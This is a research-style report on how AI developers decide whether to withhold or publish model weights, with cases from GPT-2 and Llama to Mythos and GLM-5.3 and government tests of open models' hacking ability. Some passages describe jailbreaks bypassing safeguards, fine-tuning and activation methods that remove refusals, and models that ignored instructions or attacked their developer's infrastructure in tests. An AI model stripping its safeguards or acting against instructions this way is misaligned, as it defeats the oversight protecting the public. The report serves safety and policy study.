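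According to Anthropic, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win rewards for breaking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats them across many requests. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not rule out such methods, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people using them. To help catch them, it now keeps business customers' data from these models for 30 days, which some customers will dislike. The safeguards also limited researchers, because most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model.

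*Behold Mythos!* reports that some observers saw the safety claims as marketing, but considers the split release reasonable. That release was possible only because Anthropic kept the weights. Anthropic later suspended both models for a time amid government action, then restored them. In October it replaced the single list of partners with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

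The restriction gave defenders some time, but it could not keep this level of hacking ability rare. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, that beat Fable 5 on one hacking test, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

### Who decided, and who could check

In each case the developer made the decision and chose which outsiders got access first, although Anthropic consulted American officials about Mythos. Both companies also held back their models to gain time, because they expected others to catch up. The cases differ more in what outsiders could verify.

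The concerns about GPT-2 were the easiest to check, but only afterwards, when anyone could download the full model and see how little harm it did. Customers could test GPT-3's answers, but only on OpenAI's terms. The AI Security Institute could independently confirm much of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the details of flaws that nobody had repaired yet, and it published cryptographic hashes of those details. When the details come out, people can use the hashes to confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

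Outsiders had much less information for assessing Anthropic's judgement of the overall risk. The company blacked out parts of its risk report on the model. It let its technical staff read those passages and promised to show them to some external reviewers, who could comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. According to *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, the company also failed to publish an assessment when its own policy required one. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April and says that many partners had been using the model for several weeks by then.

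Early access also gives a developer power over the people testing its model, who may not be invited back if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) drew this lesson from GPT-2 and proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets a model early. Anthropic suggested in April 2026 that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. Even then, the developer would still decide whether a model needed restricting.

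## Decisions to publish weights

In the summer of 2026 RedMonk classed 51 per cent of the 96 models it was tracking as open in some form. A company that publishes weights gives up the power to correct the model and the income from being its only supplier, so it needs a reason to publish, and the reasons on record range from scientific ideals to a shortage of chips. Safety checks before release have varied from a deliberate attempt to build the most dangerous version possible to nothing that outsiders could see.

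### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, when OpenAI's DALL-E 2 still had a waiting list. Stability AI said it wanted everyone to have the technology. The company was also almost unknown and needed attention. Two months later, investors put about $101 million into it.

The company relied on a licence that forbade certain harmful uses and on an explicit-image filter that users could easily switch off. In November it went further and removed most sexual images from the training data for version 2. Many users complained that the new version drew human bodies badly. About two weeks later the company published version 2.1, trained on less strictly filtered data. Users who disliked both could keep using version 1.

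Stable Diffusion was trained on part of LAION-5B, a public index of billions of images on the web. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index included more than a thousand known images of child abuse. Nobody had checked it well enough before training. But the researchers could find the images only because the index was public, and most developers of closed image generators have never published theirs.

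### Meta, from LLaMA to Muse

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It said that many academics lacked the computing power to study large language models, and that smaller, efficient ones would help them. To limit misuse, it approved applicants one at a time and allowed only non-commercial research. On 3 March someone posted a download link for LLaMA on the message board 4chan.

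Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. Within two weeks of the leak, hobbyists had LLaMA running on laptops, and a group at Stanford had trained the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600. In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had weighed the risk of misuse. But no obvious disaster followed, and outside developers had started to build on LLaMA, which was valuable to Meta as it tried to catch up with OpenAI.

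On 18 July 2023, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence. The licence allowed commercial use, but it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission and prohibited using the model's outputs to improve other large language models. These two restrictions protected Meta from competitors. A separate list of prohibited uses addressed misuse.

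Meta tested the model by having more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, try to make it misbehave. It held back the 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to test it properly. Open developers rarely withhold a model for this reason. But five weeks later Meta published Code Llama, a set of programming models, one of which it had built on the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2.

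For Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta ran an experiment with a comparison group, which Gopal and colleagues had not done. Pairs of volunteers spent six hours planning a fictional chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama as well. Meta found no significant difference between the two groups. The trial measured what the model added, though written plans are weak evidence of whether anyone could carry out an attack.

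Meta's terms of access have changed repeatedly:

| Model | Date | Who could have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | approved researchers, until the leak |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | anyone who accepted Meta's licence |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | the same, and users could now train other models on its answers |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | announced April 2025 | nobody |
| Muse Spark | spring 2026 | nobody at launch |
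| Muse Glimmer | announced August 2026 | anyone, once Meta published them |

RedMonk sees Meta's growing reluctance to publish weights in the time between announcement and release. Meta published Llama 2 on the day it announced it, took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1, and never published Behemoth. The 96-day gap slightly overstates the reluctance, because Meta was still training the largest Llama 3.1 model when it first described it, but the trend is real.

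At launch, Meta called Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing", which could refer to danger or to competition. RedMonk attributes some of American developers' reluctance to release weights to fear that rivals will distil their models, which would be a commercial reason. In July Meta signed the open letter in favour of open weights, while its own best model was closed. In August it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, under the permissive Apache licence, with weights "coming soon". Before releasing those weights, it announced a newer version and promised its weights too.

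Meta's present policy therefore seems to be selling access to its strongest model first and opening smaller or later ones when that suits the company. Knight (2026), in *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*, thought Meta was poised to lead the American side in open models. That may happen, but Meta had still not opened Spark when RedMonk wrote, and it does not always publish the models it announces, as it showed with Behemoth.

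### DeepSeek R1 and why Chinese companies publish

The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o1. DeepSeek also published a paper on its training method and six smaller models distilled from R1, and explicitly allowed others to train models on R1's answers. Investors had been slow to notice DeepSeek's previous model, released at Christmas, but they had noticed by 27 January, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value.

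DeepSeek explained in its paper how it had trained R1, but did not report any test of whether the model could help with weapons or hacking. A safety assessment followed in September, when the journal *Nature* published the research and people had already been using the weights for eight months. Outsiders did some of the missing work, and Casper and colleagues cite R1 as a release that let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier. Because the weights were already public, these researchers could warn people about any fault they found but could not stop the release.

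DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a closed model gives only a temporary lead, that a company's lasting advantage is its staff, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds similar motives across the industry. The attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups that an open release could help them attract investors and recruits.

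Webster's other explanation is that Chinese developers have a limited supply of chips. They need chips both to train new models and to answer users' questions, and American export controls limit how many they can buy. If a developer publishes its weights, hosting companies and customers can run the model on their own chips. The developer loses the income from those users, but it could not have served all of them anyway. This reason would weaken if chips became plentiful.

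Large companies gain in other ways. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Webster suggests that people who build on its Qwen models may bring more business to Chinese cloud services. RedMonk adds that a state fund of about $8 billion helps pay for Chinese models, so developers are under less pressure to recover their costs from users.

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, defends open release on principle. When it launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026, its founder, Tang Jie, said that science should be global and that the path to human-level AI "must never be enclosed by high walls" (Invezz, 2026). Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models that same week, so the statement was also good marketing. According to KrASIA, Z.ai's open models won it international recognition, and people familiar with its finances said it had become the largest Chinese model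 developer by recurring revenue. But KrASIA attributes much of this success to Z.ai's early move into programming tools, so a closed model might have sold well too.

Most of these motives are strongest for a company that few people have heard of. Once it is well known and has enough paying customers, it has more to lose and less to gain from giving away its best model. There are already signs of this. In 2026, Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

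### OpenAI's return with gpt-oss

Eleven days after R1 came out, Sam Altman said on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course was not the company's highest priority. OpenAI announced in March that it would publish a model. It postponed the release more than once, and in July Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

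OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version under the Apache licence on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before releasing them, it completed the worst-case study by Wallace and colleagues, the most thorough published check of this kind for any open release. OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new faults after release.

The safety work was serious, and OpenAI would have had less reason to do it for a model that stayed on its servers. But OpenAI made an open model for strategic reasons. Developers who wanted to run a model on their own machines were using Chinese models or Meta's, and Altman said he wanted the world to build on an open system made in the United States. OpenAI gave up little by releasing the model, because two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger and closed one. A company loses less by releasing its second-best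 model than its best, and the second-best is also less likely to be dangerous.

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the same two models that sort text according to a content policy the user writes. Neither release changed the company's main business. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) described OpenAI as offering open alternatives but concentrating on closed systems, which it sells to recover the cost of building them.

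### Kimi K3

Moonshot, by contrast, released its best model, Kimi K3. The company unveiled K3 on 16 July 2026, said that it rivalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and published the weights before the end of the month. Shepard reports that the launch rattled investors as well as officials in Washington.

Safety played little visible part in the timing. A month later Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before Z.ai did so in August. If he is right, Moonshot gave no such reason for K3. The American and British governments tested K3's hacking ability in July. NIST, the American standards agency, found that the model was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, though it remained well behind the strongest closed ones.

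Moonshot has been more careful about its income. It put K3 under a stricter licence than its earlier K2 models, and it sold access to K3.1 Pro for some time before publishing the model's weights. RedMonk thinks such delays used to be mainly for safety reviews and are now much more likely to be commercial. While the weights are private, every customer has to pay the developer.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week wait

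Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would keep the weights back for about two weeks. The company had started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training. The download page, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model in training for finding flaws in software. But the company did not expect the model to also become so much better at turning those flaws into working attacks.

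Z.ai's plan resembled the one Anthropic had followed with Mythos. Selected security partners would try the model in controlled conditions while Z.ai strengthened its protections, and only verified users would have access to the most sensitive functions. Baptista and Chen of Reuters list three protections: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is included in the downloaded weights. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would change or use GLM-5.3 after release.

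IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on the evening of 28 August, 14 days after announcing the model. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's abilities in cybersecurity. That may be true, but RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, whether or not they mention safety.

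According to The Batch, the company had already published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, while the full model's weights were still due.

Most of what the partners found in those two weeks is unknown, but Z.ai did publicise earlier trials with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that these trials uncovered 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. The software's owners could use the findings to fix them. But the number measures how good the model is at finding flaws, which was the reason for concern, and is no evidence that the model would refuse to help a criminal.

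Z.ai does not appear to have made its release criteria public. The download page gives programming and hacking scores, with careful notes on how Z.ai ran each test, but neither the results of the safety evaluation nor the level of danger that would have stopped publication. Reuters, WIRED, Axios and IT之家 do not mention any criteria either. Z.ai also announced the approximate release date before the evaluation ended, which suggests that it expected to publish whatever the partners found, though outsiders cannot know whether a bad result would have changed its mind.

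The licence lets anyone run, fine-tune and sell products based on GLM-5.3. It adds one safety condition, which requires an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before offering the model to others as a hosted service. This could stop a very large company from serving the model to millions of people without filters, but nearly all attackers fall below the revenue threshold. The condition also burdens the hosts best able to compete with Z.ai, much as Meta's limit of 700 million users did.

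Three outside assessments followed within two months. On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later Anthropic researchers reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards in at least 64 per cent of simulated attempts (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to find fault, but it tested what Z.ai had left out of its own account. In October the security company Irregular found that the model could complete some complex attacks and repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). By then people were downloading the model in large numbers, and its Hugging Face page has shown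 more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

Z.ai said it published the model because defenders needed it. It argued that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too, without depending on a few closed companies to choose them as partners. This is a fair criticism of how Anthropic distributed Mythos, but it does not explain why a two-week delay was long enough. Anthropic's partners had nine weeks before a similar model went on general sale, and even then it came with filters that Anthropic could adjust. Wagner nonetheless saw Z.ai's delay as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated about the risks of open weights. He is probably right about the direction, since Moonshot had not offered even this much a month earlier.

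### What developers disclose before release

Most open releases come with far less information about risk than gpt-oss did. SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian article about Chinese developers, reports that only nine of 857 releases, about one per cent, had a public risk assessment before launch. The 857 must include many small models and minor variants that pose little risk, so the figure probably overstates the neglect. The share among models near the frontier would be more useful.

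Long documentation can still omit information that matters for safety. Casper and colleagues, who reviewed research on open-weight risk, give the example of data filtering, which means removing dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. Some teams have used filtering to cut a model's knowledge of biological weapons substantially, but OpenAI found a version of it ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that details of the method explain the different results, but they cannot compare the attempts precisely because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed or how much computing power it used. The next developer who wants to build a safer open model therefore has to work out again which details matter.

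Developers have reason to withhold the data recipes that Mozilla found missing from open releases, because copyright holders might sue and competitors might copy a good recipe. Those reasons do not apply to safety test results. A developer may have grounds to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it could still publish a score and the limit it had set.

Neither OpenAI nor Z.ai published such a limit, so nobody outside could check either company's decision against a rule.

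DeepSeek may be the first of the leading Chinese developers to change this. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek put a policy on its website that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. At about the same time, MiniMax, another Chinese company, announced its M4 model and said that in the company's own tests M4 had broken published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken before and had attacked the company's infrastructure. MiniMax said it had restricted some of these abilities in the public version and would offer them only to a few approved research institutions in China.

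## How far open models trail closed ones

Withholding a model keeps its abilities from the public only until somebody publishes the weights of one that is as good. The lag between closed and open models is therefore how long withholding works. Supporters of withholding count on this lag to give defenders time to prepare, while others take a short lag as evidence that withholding is futile. A commentator in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on tightening cybersecurity. The lag also matters to a hospital or start-up that relies on open models, because its technology is that far behind the best closed models.

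Some of the most detailed measurements concern hacking, which government institutes in Britain and the United States test regularly.

### The British study of July 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each of which may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them with earlier closed models on short tasks and a long simulated attack.

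The 70 short tasks covered skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen were suited to people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 to apprentices, 19 to practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and eight to experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

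The long test was the 32-step attack on a company network that AISI also gave to Mythos Preview. Each model had ten attempts. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

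AISI estimates from these results that the gap is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well, but V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the network attack. The 2025 figure comes from internal tests that AISI has not described in detail, so the narrowing is harder to check than the current gap.

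The open models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Test | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length run of the network attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task, GLM-5.2 against Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One short task, V4-Pro against Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

(The short-task costs cover only tasks that both models solved every time.)

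Someone could run V4-Pro about 44 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 solution. A comparison that gives every model the same number of attempts leaves out this advantage. AISI used other hosting companies for the open models, so its costs may have differed.

AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also gave less weight to the network result, which came from a smaller set of tests. A model that stalls halfway through an attack may lack the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan, and the test does not distinguish between these causes. The simulated network had no defenders, and the study tested only hacking.

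The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched also date from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest increases in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make similar gains.

### American tests and the joint test of Kimi K3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar answer about GLM-5.2 by a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking ability, and with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability.

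CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, where examiners have to compare pupils and questions on one scale. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. For the overall scale, these results came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance, a model 400 points stronger should succeed about 91 per cent of the time. The method makes good use of scattered results, but it gives each model only one ability per scale, which hides whether the model is stronger on some tasks than on others.

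CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *ExploitBench*, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. The American models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 did not achieve it on any.

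K3 did better on the 32-step network attack. It reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its average was much closer to Mythos Preview's 22 steps in April than to that of the best models of July. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the external safeguards on the American models, so the scores compare what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

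### GLM-5.3 beside Mythos

GLM-5.3 closed much of the remaining distance in August. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own comparison of it with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours the gap had widened, to 130 tasks against 247.

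Other testers, including CAISI, support the broad picture. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This fits Z.ai's claim. Irregular tested the model on thirteen multi-stage attacks, and AsiaOne reports that the model completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

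Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview, the model their company had withheld, and concluded that both are strong at building complete attacks without human help. The two models' published scores are also similar. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym in Anthropic's tests, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports, and 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 are within three points of both. Different teams ran these tests with different settings, so such small differences mean little, but GLM-5.3 appears roughly to match Mythos Preview and to fall well short of Mythos 5.

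The simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the attacks and was comparing its own products with a competitor's, so this result needs more caution than the one about ability. Outsiders have largely confirmed the ability result, and it does little to make Anthropic look good.

### The gap in general ability

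Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months on this index since January. The average gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months in October 2025, so the general gap grew slightly while, according to AISI, the hacking gap shrank.

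Raschka measured a 64-day gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no open model had beaten K3.1 Pro in the 29 days since. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap on release day measures how quickly an open developer caught up. It then grows every day until a better open model appears, so the current gap measures how long ago closed models reached the level of the best open model available now.

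The same distinction affects Epoch AI's figure for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count this gap back from late October. Counted from the day Z.ai published the weights, it would be four to five months.

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Gap |
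|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | hacking overall | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry | hacking overall | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months, as of October |
| Edwards and Emberson | general ability | best open models of early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by December |

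Researchers can also compare models by how long the tasks they complete would take a human expert. In a study summarised by 4o4 AI, security professionals helped estimate these times for hacking tasks. GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months on this measure. Evidence on biology is rougher. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

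### Why the estimates differ

Part of the answer is the age of the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every model with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once nearly every new model can solve a test, it no longer shows which is better. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2, in per cent, show how much this matters:

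| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairing public software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
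| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models in the first two rows but scored about half as much as they did on PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't train models on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

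The gap also depends on the task. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in June that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding flaws. Much of that report relied on tests by the security company Semgrep, whose co-founder Drew Dennison was more careful. He told SC Media that GLM-5.2 had beaten Anthropic's programming tool at detecting one kind of flaw, but that no open model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. Both accounts can be right, but someone who read only the first could have concluded that the gap had already closed in June, two months before GLM-5.3 came out.

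Distillation may explain some of this unevenness, if Moonshot did train K3 on a Claude model's answers, as American officials allege. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few attacks. A model trained on those answers could do well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench, as K3 did. If this is right, the safeguards on a hosted model also slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities to competitors.

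That protection did not last long. Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments during training, according to Axios. A developer that can check automatically whether an attack works does not need a rival's examples, so filters on closed models can delay this kind of progress but probably cannot prevent it.

### How much time the Mythos restriction gained

Anthropic announced its restriction of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. If the two models have comparable hacking ability, the public waited just under five months for open weights at that level.

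This was faster than earlier trends suggested. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. An open model that stayed the usual four to seven months behind that trend would have matched Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after April, between March and June 2027. Both figures are uncertain, but the comparison suggests that defenders should not plan around an average gap.

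How much of the 143 days Anthropic can take credit for depends on what it would otherwise have done. It has never published the weights of its leading models, and the realistic alternative was to sell filtered access at once, as it did with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Compared with that, limiting the model to selected partners gained 63 days, and only against misuse that the filters would have missed. Compared with publishing the weights in April, withholding them gained all 143 days.

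The public also had some of the same ability during those months. GPT-5.5, released in April, did better than Mythos Preview on security puzzles in CAISI's tests but worse at building exploits. SC Media reports that its successor, GPT-5.6, surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in July, although OpenAI reserved its strongest defensive functions for approved users. But some defenders had longer than 143 days, because they received Mythos Preview before the announcement.

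The number of days defenders have does not measure how well they use them. A company that takes a year to install a patch gains little from five months' notice, and Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase within months. Attackers also may not start using an open model as soon as it is released. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 has the same base, so a criminal group would need to buy or rent powerful hardware and learn to work with it.

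The most important point missing from comparisons of open and closed models is that attackers may not need the strongest one. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could already use a model at GLM-5.2's level to manage teams of hacking agents through the stages of a break-in, running it privately where no developer can see them. By this argument, such a group would have had what it needed in June, while access to Mythos, a stronger model, was still restricted.

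## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

The months between a closed model and its open equivalent would matter less if open models kept their developers' safeguards. Some have few to begin with. When SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Other developers train their open models to refuse such tasks, and researchers have spent several years looking for safeguards that last once anyone can change the weights.

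### Why ordinary safeguards come off

A hosted service's filters and monitoring run outside the model, so they do not come with the downloaded weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that rules about who may use a model also fail, because anyone can already obtain the weights. Tse and colleagues add that a hosting company can label everything a model produces as AI-made, but people who run their own copies can strip the labels out.

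Refusals are part of a model's weights, but a little more training can remove them. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. A much shorter stage then teaches it how to behave, including what to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the result of this later training as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. This fits the finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in each of thirteen models depends on a single direction in the model's activations.

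*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Tampering raised every model's score above 0.74 while reducing its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. The harmfulness score measures willingness and does not show that the answers would work. Greater size does not prevent tampering, since OpenAI cut refusals to nearly zero by retraining its own much larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

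People also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can do this, so a hospital that teaches a model its record-keeping style may end up with a less cautious model than it downloaded.

In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper said Hugging Face had about 7,000 ready-made models that don't refuse requests. The Centre for Future Generations counts hundreds made from gpt-oss alone.

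### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If refusals only hide what a model knows, a model that never learned it should be harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

The team began with 24,453 documents on biology that is close to weapons research but fairly harmless in itself, and had another language model extract key terms from them. A word search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. About 92 per cent of documents passed, and the strict version of the filter removed the rest. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the last phase of training to a classifier, a small model trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, and kept those the classifier judged harmless. This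 cut the share of documents removed in that phase from about 9 per cent to 5. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

The team tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on this set, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a second version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

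The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on the same 24,453 documents. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights, each made after a batch of examples), or about 305 million tokens. This was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on Wikipedia articles, as an innocent user might do, restored none of the knowledge.

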